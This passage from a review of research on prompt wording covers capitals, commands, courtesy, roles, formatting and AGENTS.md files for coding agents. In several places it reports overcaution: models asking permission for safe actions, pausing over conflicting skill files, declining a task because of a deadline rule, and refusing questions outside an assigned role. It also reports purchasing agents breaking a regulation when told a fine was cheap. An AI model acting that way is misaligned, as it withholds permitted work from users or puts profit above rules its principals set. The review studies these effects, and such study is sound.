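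The evidence on removal is stronger. Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of their files. The average file grew in length by 226%. Two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that each removed at least three-quarters of a file. He tracked 52 files through their first such rewrite, and they grew faster afterwards, by 4.8% per commit (a saved set of changes) compared with 2.8% before.

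Outside these rewrites, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added it. He writes the chance of deleting an instruction at age *a*, counted in commits, as

h(a) ≈ s(a) · e^(−ba)

where s(a) is the chance that the instruction is no longer needed and e^(−ba) is the chance that someone still knows its purpose. His estimate of b is 0.222, which means that the chance of knowing the purpose halves every ln 2 / 0.222 ≈ 3.1 commits. Because h(a) shrinks so quickly, the chances of deletion at all ages add up to a finite number, and some share of instructions survives every one of them. He puts that share at 74.5%. On this model, a file that gains four instructions per commit keeps three of them until the next rewrite.

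Chakrabarti found that a constant rate of deletion fit the data better than a model in which bad instructions are deleted early and good ones survive. Because the histories are only observational, he also ran an experiment. He took prompts from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, hid the instructions, and had a language model rebuild them over 51 rounds from partial reports of what had failed. Prompts without notes ended up 211% larger than necessary. When the model could attach a note to each instruction saying why it was there, the excess was 1.4%, and the prompts satisfied the same share of the hidden requirements. Only the model rebuilding the prompt saw the notes, whereas Anthropic advises explaining rules to the model that has to follow them. In the real files, fewer than 1% of instructions record a reason.

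Smaller studies also found that instruction files grow. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) examined edits to headings in 448 files and found 383 additions and 149 deletions in the category for tools and agent settings. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. He then capped its size, and the rules moved into other files. He cut the total by a third, but it grew by 27% within three weeks. Only 23 of his 118 recorded failures led to a new or edited prose rule, but those were enough to produce this growth.

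This explains why prompts contain so many rules, but only partly explains their tone. A prohibition written after a failure may well begin with "NEVER". A writer adding a fortieth rule also has a reason to make it stand out from the other 39, though this is conjecture. If it is right, emphasis would become less effective as more rules use it, because a capitalised rule stands out less among other capitalised rules.

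Emphatic wording may also have spread by copying, and Patsakis and colleagues found clear cases of copied text. More than half of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a coding agent, also occur in the prompt for Cline, as do half of those in a prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy. The overlap with RooCode is expected, because RooCode is an open version of Cline's own code. The sentence that introduces CodeBuddy is the same as Cline's except for the name. Shared text is rare elsewhere. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and GitHub Copilot CLI are very close in meaning but have almost no wording in common. Direct copying can therefore account for emphatic wording in a handful of products, but not across 62 companies. People could still pick up the style of a published prompt without copying its sentences, as they do with legal letters. Patsakis and colleagues found similar layouts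 in prompts with no shared text, but they did not compare the use of capitals.

Writers may also keep emphatic wording because they judge a prompt from one or two trials. Suppose the online shop's model obeys "Reply with the category only" on 80% of emails. The developer sees it fail, changes "only" to "ONLY" and tries again. Even if the capitals do nothing, the next answer will be right 80% of the time, and the next two will both be right 64% of the time. The developer will usually conclude that capitals work. It is conjecture that developers test this way. The image experiments come closest to a real case, because participants saw only one image per prompt before deciding what to change. In the copying experiment, the researchers generated ten images for each prompt because a single image was too noisy a measure of the prompt's quality.

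Models now write many prompts. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other coding agents have a built-in command that drafts a context file for the project. These drafts can be long, and a better model does not necessarily write a shorter one. In a 15-round version of Chakrabarti's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote prompts with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 3.1 times as many, and Claude Opus 5 wrote 6.7 times as many. Opus 5's prompts satisfied 45% of the hidden requirements and Haiku's satisfied 41%, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the idea that models make prompts longer. They may also add capitals, but that is conjecture, and they cannot have started the habit because people were already recommending "You MUST" in 2023.

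### What companies reported after cutting their prompts

Anthropic reports that it cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The old prompt limited code comments to one line, a rule that illustrates why the company thought the longer prompt was doing harm. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". These instructions came from the system prompt, skill files and the user. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder first.

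If a user's project has a paragraph of explanation above every function, the old prompt made the agent choose between the one-line limit and the project's habits. The replacement tells the agent to follow the surrounding code, so it would write the paragraph in this project but not in a sparsely commented one. The replacement also dropped the word "never", but it resolved the conflict by removing the limit. A calmer version of the old rule would have left the agent with the same two incompatible instructions.

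The figure of 80% also overstates how much guidance the agent lost. Anthropic moved its instructions for code review and verification into skills, which Claude Code loads when it needs them. The full definitions of some tools also load only when the agent searches for them. Some of the deleted text repeated instructions that were already in the tool descriptions. Anthropic has not published how much of the text it moved, merged or dropped.

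"No measurable loss" depends on what the evaluations could measure. A test of a few hundred tasks could easily miss a two-point loss, and Anthropic has not said how many tasks it used. Coding evaluations also usually check whether the program works, so they might not detect a change in comment quality, which was the whole purpose of the comment rule.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. The company calls these ranges directional and says that results will vary. It doesn't say whether the score increase is in percentage points or relative to the old score. A score of 60% would rise to at least 70% in the first case and to at least 66% in the second. A coding agent usually resends its system prompt at every step, so part of the token saving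 may come from the shorter prompt itself, even if the agent works exactly as before.

In the same guide, OpenAI warns against repeating instructions such as "ask first" or "wait for approval", because the repetition can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe and expected actions. This warning is more relevant to emphasis than the headline figures are, since a second "ask first" stresses the instruction without changing its content. OpenAI gives no numbers for the effect.

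OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 describes a similar problem at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor's prompt had a section, in a tag whose name began with "maximize", that told the model to be "THOROUGH" and get the "FULL" picture before replying. This had helped with older models, which needed encouragement to look through the code. GPT-5 did so unprompted, and on small tasks the instruction led it to search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor took "maximize" out of the tag and softened the wording, and found that the model then made better decisions about when to search. Of all the companies' reports, this one comes closest to isolating a change of tone. But "be thorough" is a request for more searching even in lowercase, and Cursor weakened the request and the emphasis together.

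Company evaluations like these deserve some weight because the companies test on their own products, can afford many runs, and would suffer if a shorter prompt made those products worse. Anthropic's cut is good evidence that much of a long prompt can be removed without obvious damage on the tasks it tested. But outsiders cannot check the tasks, the number of runs or the spread of the results, and a company has little reason to publish the cuts that failed. The companies also removed examples, repetition, tool descriptions, contradictions and emphatic wording all at once. Any of these removals could explain a rise in scores, and one could even have done harm that the others outweighed. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, which would show which group mattered, but the companies' published figures don't separate the groups. Even that method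 would not isolate the effect of emphatic wording, because removing a group of instructions also removes their content.

### Pauses over conflicting files

A model that follows instructions more closely will also do so when the instructions are bad. Unclear or conflicting skill files can cause GPT-6 Astra to pause. To prevent this, OpenAI suggests telling the model explicitly that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. It also suggests asking the model to distinguish between what a skill requires and how the model has interpreted it, since the model may have paused because it mistook a guideline for a ban.

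Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran into the same problem by accident with Claude models. One of his skill files has a rule that the agent should stop and ask before doing non-essential work on tools when a deadline is near. For his replays he restored the repository to an earlier state, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines looked imminent. Asked to do a task and estimate its running time, Sonnet 4.5 went ahead in all six runs, while Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each declined in all six. The newer models were following the rule as written, which spoiled that part of his experiment. This is an anecdote, with six runs per model on one task, but outsiders can examine it in some detail.

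The same replays suggest that some old rules are no longer needed. He had once added a rule telling agents to check the newest log entry, because one had quoted a decision he had since reversed. Without that rule, Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all three runs. But a different model made the original mistake, and three successes are too few to retire a rule with confidence. An agent that still made the mistake a third of the time would get through three runs without an error 30% of the time.

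### Trials of AGENTS.md files

Independent researchers have tested whether context files help coding agents. In the largest of these trials, Gloaguen and colleagues gave four agents real programming tasks and checked the results with automated tests. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model. On 138 tasks from projects with their own context files, the researchers compared the developers' file, a file the agent drafted with its built-in command, and no file. On another 300 tasks, from popular projects without context files, they compared the agent's file with no file.

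| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by the agent | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Drafted by the agent | 138 | −2% | 0.37 |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the drafted ones (p = 0.038). The drafted files raised costs by 20–23%. The developers' files also raised costs, for example from an average of $1.15 to $1.30 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

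The agents acted on what the files said. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 did about 20% more hidden reasoning on the tasks with developers' files. The files often asked for this extra work, but it didn't help the agents finish the task. Nearly all the files that three of the four models drafted contained an overview of the project, yet the agents reached the relevant code no sooner with a context file than without one.

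*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) objects that this trial does not identify which kinds of instruction raise the cost or lower the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues tried removing particular categories from the drafted files, but the results did not change. The question remains open for the developers' files, which are more useful.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found almost the opposite effect on cost. With a context file, agents wrote 20% fewer output tokens on average, and the median task time fell from 99 seconds to 70. Most of the reduction in tokens came from a small number of runs that had used very many. The trials may differ because a file saves the agent a long search on some tasks but leads it to run extra checks on others, so the average depends on the mix of tasks.

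In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) proposes that the two trials disagree because one used OpenAI's agents and the other Anthropic's. That cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both. Khatri's own trial compared no context, the full AGENTS.md file in every prompt, and a set of topic files that the agent could open as needed, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without context and 56% with the full file, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. The trial was far too small to settle the matter. By Khatri's own simulation, it would have missed a true effect of 30 points more than 40% of the time, and detecting an effect of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Adding runs of the same tasks would help much less than adding tasks, since most tasks were so easy or so hard for an agent that it passed or failed every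 run.

Khatri examined the failed runs that came closest to passing and found that the agents had usually made an engineering mistake. In one run, the agent implemented the right optimisation but with a bug. In another, it refreshed an expired login only after an error, when the task required doing so in advance. No general guide to the project would have prevented these mistakes.

One file may have changed how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler project, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average task time fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed these differences only after the fact, on five tasks, and neither is statistically significant. But it is plausible that the warning reduced the number of test runs, because an agent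 could otherwise learn how long the tests take only by running them.

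## Experiments on capitals, courtesy, commands and assigned roles

When companies shortened their prompts, they changed wording and content together. An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by changing only the case of a word or the opening of a request. Researchers have run many such tests on courtesy and roles, but very few on capitals in instructions.

### Capitals

When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether capitals shift these weights in 13 open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. Nine of the models, including two reasoning models, handle only text, and the other four also handle images.

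The text tests used reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. In each item, the researchers used the benchmark's labels to find the correct answer, then changed its case and sometimes the case of the text around it. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in capitals raised its share of attention by about 2 percentage points. Alternating case, as in "cOrReCt", raised it more, by 2.8 points, but made the model less accurate.

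Capitals improved accuracy in the seven text models that don't reason before answering, with average gains across the tests of up to 8.95 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on one of the multiple-choice sets, where its score rose from 29.6% to 44.4%. In the two reasoning models, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point.

However, these capitals marked the right answer, which may have helped Llama choose it. That can't be the whole explanation, because alternating case also marked the correct option but lowered accuracy. Someone writing a prompt for a real task doesn't know the answer in advance, so they can't use capitals in this way. Capitalizing "MUST" stresses a requirement without indicating the answer.

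When Dillitzer and colleagues put the entire input in capitals, Qwen2.5-7B's attention to the answer rose by 1.2 points, a little over half the increase from capitalising the answer alone. This result is relevant to prompts with many capitalised rules because it fits the conjecture that emphasis weakens when everything is emphasised, though the researchers measured attention to an answer rather than obedience to a rule.

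Direct tests of emphatic wording are hard to find. Such a test would compare how often a model obeys the same rules written with "must" and with "MUST". *Control Illusion* (2025) tested something similar by telling models which of two competing constraints had priority. Explicitly marking the constraints raised GPT-4o's rate of obeying the right one from 37% to 71%, and the other five models also improved. But unlike capitals, which only add stress, the labels told the models which constraint was which.

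The closest thing to a test of typographic emphasis was accidental. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) had Claude Code's system prompt translated into three languages and measured how well models followed it. On an instruction to prefer a certain tool for searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5 out of 1 in English and 1 in Mandarin, where the translation had put "prefer" in bold. According to Mason, the bold type made the instruction clearer. But the language also changed, so this is only weak evidence that emphasis can help when a model is neglecting a rule.

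### Commands, prohibitions and reasons

The evidence on how to phrase a rule is better. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) took 86 programming tasks from Gloaguen and colleagues' benchmark and added one line to the tasks' context files. The line told the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed, which a program could check. The researchers worded the line in four ways and ran each agent three times on each version of each task. The table gives the share of sessions in which every added or changed function had the comment.

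| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With Sonnet 5, the "never" version did 54 points worse than the plain request. With Opus 5 it did 7 points worse, which was not statistically significant. So "never" doesn't always make a rule stronger. But the tested sentence used a prohibition to request an action, so the reader has to combine "never" with "without" to work out what to do. Many of the emphatic rules in real prompts just ban something, such as ellipses or em-dashes. The experiment is a good reason not to turn a request into a prohibition,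 but it provides little evidence about "never" in an ordinary ban.

The reason given was that a code-audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. Adding it made no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's from a very low level. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's advice to explain rules, because Anthropic argues that an explanation helps Claude handle cases the rule doesn't mention, and this rule already covered every case. The result suggests that a reason adds little to a mechanical rule and can even lower compliance.

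The "if" version has the same scope as the plain request, but all three agents that responded to wording followed it less often than the plain request. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent has to notice that the condition applies before it can act. They point out that they tested only one sentence of each kind, so any of the differences could come from the particular sentence used. The 86 tasks come from only ten projects, which makes the p-values somewhat too low.

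Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, had more sentences to compare. They asked eleven models 100 short questions, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers to every version. These are the results for six ways of stating the length:

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
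| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

"Never" worked little or no better than "do not". Both did significantly worse than the positive instruction, which supports the common advice to tell a model what to do. But two other negative instructions, including the very awkward "Do not fail to", did about as well as the positive one. Those two contain the phrase "exactly N words", which the three less effective instructions lack.

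A follow-up with nine models supports the same conclusion. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" is a positive instruction, but it scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the original and 33.8% for the worst of the "avoid" versions. The score seems to depend on whether the sentence states the target compactly, which negative sentences often don't. The effect also varies by model. Rewording the instruction as "Use no word count except N" moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth and reversed the order of 24% of model pairs.

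Two more experiments compare commands with statements of fact. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When told in the system prompt that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for large purchases, ten models chose one every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of cases. When told that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, the models chose a certified supplier at rates ranging from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash at 40%.

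Okamoto and colleagues describe this as a change of framing with the content held constant, but the sentence they quote for the second version doesn't say what the regulation requires. A model that bought the cheaper toner may therefore not have been ignoring a politely worded rule. Their other result is more useful to people who attach consequences to instructions. With the firm wording, adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine only $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. The added sentence was accurate background, but it also suggested that breaking the rule would be profitable.

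Mason rewrote one block of Claude Code's prompt from commands into a list of facts, such as "Disabled" followed by tool names. This reduced the variation in compliance between languages by 81%, averaged over four models. Most of the effect came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had ignored the Mandarin commands completely but obeyed the Mandarin list every time. The p-value of 0.045, or one in 22, was the lowest the method could have produced, because one of the study's 22 test questions concerned the rewritten block. Haiku already followed the English commands perfectly, so the experiment gives no reason to replace commands with facts in English prompts. The rewrite also changed the layout from prose to bullets.

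### "Please", "I order you" and insults

Courtesy is easier to study than emphasis, because a polite or rude opening can go in front of any question. Meincke and colleagues, mostly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They ran each question 100 times with each opening, so the differences of around 60 points they found on individual questions are too large to be sampling noise.

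The researchers counted a question as passed if the model got it right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Across two models, this gave six comparisons of the polite and commanding openings, and only one difference was significant. By the 51-run standard, GPT-4o mini's pass rate was about 7 points lower when it was ordered than when it was asked politely. GPT-4o's was 4 points higher when it was ordered. These results don't support advice about whether to be polite. Removing a sentence that told the model how to phrase its final answer had a larger effect, lowering by 12 points the share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right in all 100 runs.

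Later in 2025, a much smaller study attracted attention by finding that rude prompts improved accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions with five kinds of opening, ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Across ten runs, accuracy rose steadily as the openings became ruder, from 80.8% for the very polite ones to 84.8% for the very rude ones.

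A gap of 4 points on 50 questions is two questions. The differences were highly significant in the paper's tests, but those tests compared the ten runs with one another, so they show only that GPT-4o did slightly better on these 50 questions fairly consistently, not that it would do better on 50 others. The rude prompts were also partly polite, since every prompt contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question."

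The best evidence against the original finding comes from later work by the same two researchers. In a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the 50-question test in February 2026 and added a set of 570 questions from 57 subjects. For *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), published in July, they again used 570 questions but told the models to write out their reasoning. The table shows accuracy with the very rude opening minus accuracy with the very polite one, in percentage points.

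| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | 50 | +4.0 | – | – | – |
| Repeat, February 2026 | 50 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| Larger set | 570 | +0.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| Larger set, reasoning written out | 570 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same 50 questions again, its 4-point advantage from rudeness almost vanished. The neutral prompts, which had come in the middle the first time, did worst in the repeat. Flash Lite's results show more clearly why small question sets can mislead. Its score with a very rude prompt was 8 points higher than with a neutral one on the 50 questions, but 4 points lower on the 570.

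Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested one very polite and one very rude opening from the original study on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They ran each question ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and calculated margins of error across questions rather than runs. Of 54 comparisons between tones within a subject, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. All four were in philosophy or law. In the largest, Llama scored 3.2 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.

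Pooling the subjects made most of the effects smaller, though Llama still scored about 2 points lower on the humanities questions when the prompt was insulting. Gemini showed no significant effect anywhere. Rudeness may lower scores slightly in general, since the politer version scored higher in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved very rude prompts.

These are all multiple-choice tests, which don't measure how well a model explains itself. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored written answers on eight qualities, including clarity, depth, conciseness and toxicity. They wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, at five levels of politeness, and gave them to five models after a polite conversation, after an impolite one and with no prior conversation, for a total of 22,500 answers.

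Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, and impolite ones lowered it. The best style differed by language: courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. This gain is hard to compare with a gain in accuracy, because it may come from friendlier or fuller answers that are no more correct. Such answers could still be useful to a shop that replies to customers, but the gain has no value when the answer is a single word such as "billing".

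### Why small studies of tone disagree

Meincke and colleagues found that effects varied widely from question to question, which explains much of the disagreement. If an opening helps on some questions and hurts on others, its average effect depends on which questions the researchers choose.

The results of Cai and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much. They calculate the margin of error of a difference between two tones as

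margin = t · s / √N

where N is the number of questions, s is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next, and t is about 2. For GPT-4o mini on 311 philosophy questions, the margin was 2.3 points, which makes s about 20 points. With the same s and only 50 questions, the margin would be nearly 6 points. So even if tone had no effect on average, a gap of 4 points in either direction would be unremarkable. Two teams could each write 50 good questions, run them carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

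With 570 questions the margin falls to about 1.7 points. Most of the differences in the table's last two rows are smaller than that, but Flash Lite's loss of 5.6 points is larger. Dobariya and Kumar found another large drop in the same test, where GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats such as "I will destroy you". They suggest that the model uses effort to check a hostile prompt for safety problems, but call the idea speculative.

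These larger effects also disappeared in the July test, where GPT-5-nano scored 86.9% with a threat and 86.4% with a neutral prompt. One likely reason is that the models had been told to reason step by step, which would fit the finding that capitals barely affect reasoning models. But the July study also used a different threat, to wipe the model's "environment". Two sentences that researchers give the same label, such as "threatening", "rude" or "polite", can have quite different effects.

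### Answer length and cost

Tone appears to affect the length of an answer more than its accuracy. In the July study, accuracy varied by 0.8 to 3 points across seven tones, depending on the model. GPT-4o's answers averaged 223 tokens with the rude prompt and 291 with the flattering one. Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one. Developers pay for each token of output, so Flash Lite's output would cost 80% more with the polite prompt than with the neutral one, for a slightly lower score.

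The wording of the prompts explains much of this. The rude one includes "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is a request for a short answer. The very rude one forbids "useless commentary", and the neutral one asks for "the single letter" of the correct option. The polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. Kumar and Dobariya kept the openings to similar lengths so that extra words wouldn't distort the comparison, but they didn't control for what each prompt asked the model to do.

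Two of the openings, the flattering one (with praise for the model's "infinite wisdom") and the very polite one (with a hope that its day is going well), make no request about length or care. The average answer lengths with these two openings differed by less than 4% on every model. Both are friendly, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of hostility, but it suggests that a developer who wants shorter answers could ask for them without being rude.

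Shorter answers were sometimes less accurate, but on Flash Lite the rude prompt lowered accuracy even though it produced longer answers than the neutral one. The model got 25 questions right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. In about 20 of these it picked a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. The difference in overall accuracy implies that about eight questions went the other way, and a split this uneven would be rare by chance (p ≈ 0.005, with no allowance for the other pairs of tones). The neutral answers more often included a final check of the options.

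### Assigned roles

Using role prompts such as "You are an experienced customer service agent" is among the oldest prompting advice, and the AI companies still recommend it. The Wharton group tested such prompts in its fourth report, described in the school's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton. The researchers gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law. Some prompts cast the model as an expert in the subject, others as an expert in another field, a layperson or a child.

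The expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy. In most cases they did no better than a prompt with no role, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. Matching the expert to the question, such as using a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference. Unhelpful roles had a clearer effect. Asking for answers in the role of a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

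Telling a model to be a toddler can make its answers worse, even though telling it to be an expert doesn't improve them. A role gives the model no new knowledge, and an instruction-trained model has already been trained to answer hard questions correctly, so the expert role asks for nothing new. Some models follow the toddler role by answering less accurately.

A role can also make a model less useful by narrowing what it will do. Models assigned expertise that didn't match the question sometimes declined to answer, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. If the online shop called its model a billing specialist, the model might decline to answer an email about a damaged parcel because deliveries fall outside that role.

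The usual reply is that roles are meant to set the tone and focus of an answer, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the report, largely agrees. He told Knowledge at Wharton that roles don't matter for factual work but are "still immensely useful" because they produce very different responses for different kinds of work. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on roles as mixed, then tests expert roles on open-ended questions and judges the answers on several qualities rather than mainly on accuracy.

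The reply is reasonable, but if a role prompt is meant to set the tone, it should be compared with a plain description of that tone. The shop could tell its model to be a customer service agent, or it could ask for two or three friendly sentences that apologise once and say what happens next. The role is shorter and may cover situations the description leaves out, but the model has to infer what the shop wants from whatever it has learned about customer service agents, including bad ones. A fair test would have customers or staff compare the replies without knowing which prompt produced them. The question hardly arises for sorting emails, because a one-word answer has no tone to set.

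## Experiments on layout, length and the number of rules

Two prompts with the same words can still be different input to a model, because colons, line breaks and bullet points are tokens too. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when the wording or layout changes but the meaning doesn't. Early studies found it to be worryingly high. Later work suggests that stronger models are much less sensitive, and that part of the early variation came from how researchers scored answers. The number of rules in a prompt affects results more consistently than their layout does.

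### Separators, spacing and case

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting features that few people would expect to matter. Their grammar splits a prompt format into a label such as "Passage", the label's case, the separator after it, the space between fields, and the numbering style. Replacing a colon with a dash, or "(A)" with "[I]", produces an equivalent format. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten equivalent formats at random and tested them on LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, with one or five worked examples in each prompt.

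The spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst, had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In a stereotype classification task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Larger models, instruction training and extra examples did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points.

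No formatting feature reliably raised accuracy. Changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised it by 10 points on one task, while putting labels in capitals raised it by 7 points on another. Sclar and colleagues also built chains of three formats, each differing from the previous one in a single feature. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along a third of the chains, the same share that random ordering would produce. So a developer who improves a layout one small change at a time has little reason to expect the next change to help.

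Some failures of this kind come from how text is split into tokens. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model solved between 0% and 34% of the HumanEval programming problems, depending on which of nine endings the prompt had. Two endings with line breaks brought the score to almost zero. Tokenizers often merge a line break with the spaces after it, so a prompt that ends in a line break can make the model continue from a token boundary that was rare in its training data. This problem should be rarer in chat products, where the template ends every message with the same marker.

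### Stronger models and better scoring

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with newer models and two worked examples per prompt. On ten tasks, the average spread was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Chance accounts for part of any spread. If ten equally good formats each had a standard error of 1 point, the expected gap between the best and worst results would be about 3 points. GPT-4.1's average is therefore close to what noise could produce, although both large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

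In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found that stability and accuracy tend to go together across 132,000 prompt variants that differed in wording. Part of this link is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from crude scoring. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the benchmarks' usual methods and also with a second model that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

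The usual method for scoring these multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, rather than checking the model's answer. On MATH, where the scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, the results were steady under both methods. So a program can score answers well if it accepts correct answers in different forms.

However, Seleznyov and colleagues found that results varied less when they compared probabilities than when they read the generated answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with generated answers that had to match exactly. Their worked examples may explain the difference from Hua's result, because the examples showed the model what form its answer should take, but the tasks also differed.

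*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reports an extreme scoring failure. The study's templates also changed the required answer format. When a template required JSON, the open model Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with a Markdown code marker. The scoring program could read only 3% of the answers, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all the templates, Phi-4's accuracy varied by an average of 76 points per task, compared with 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. Mehta also capped answers at 24 tokens, which leaves little room for anything besides the answer.

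A judge can also be too lenient, which could hide real differences. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether answers followed all five rules they were given. It approved 82% of the answers, while a program that checked the rules exactly approved 57%. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier, and Hua and colleagues found that human raters mostly agreed with their judge.

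The averages from those human ratings hide differences between templates on individual questions. For 27% of questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the raters judged the answer correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this happened for almost half. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found a similar pattern in four models. The interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results, and a single template was rarely the best or worst throughout.

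### Markdown, JSON, tables and plain text

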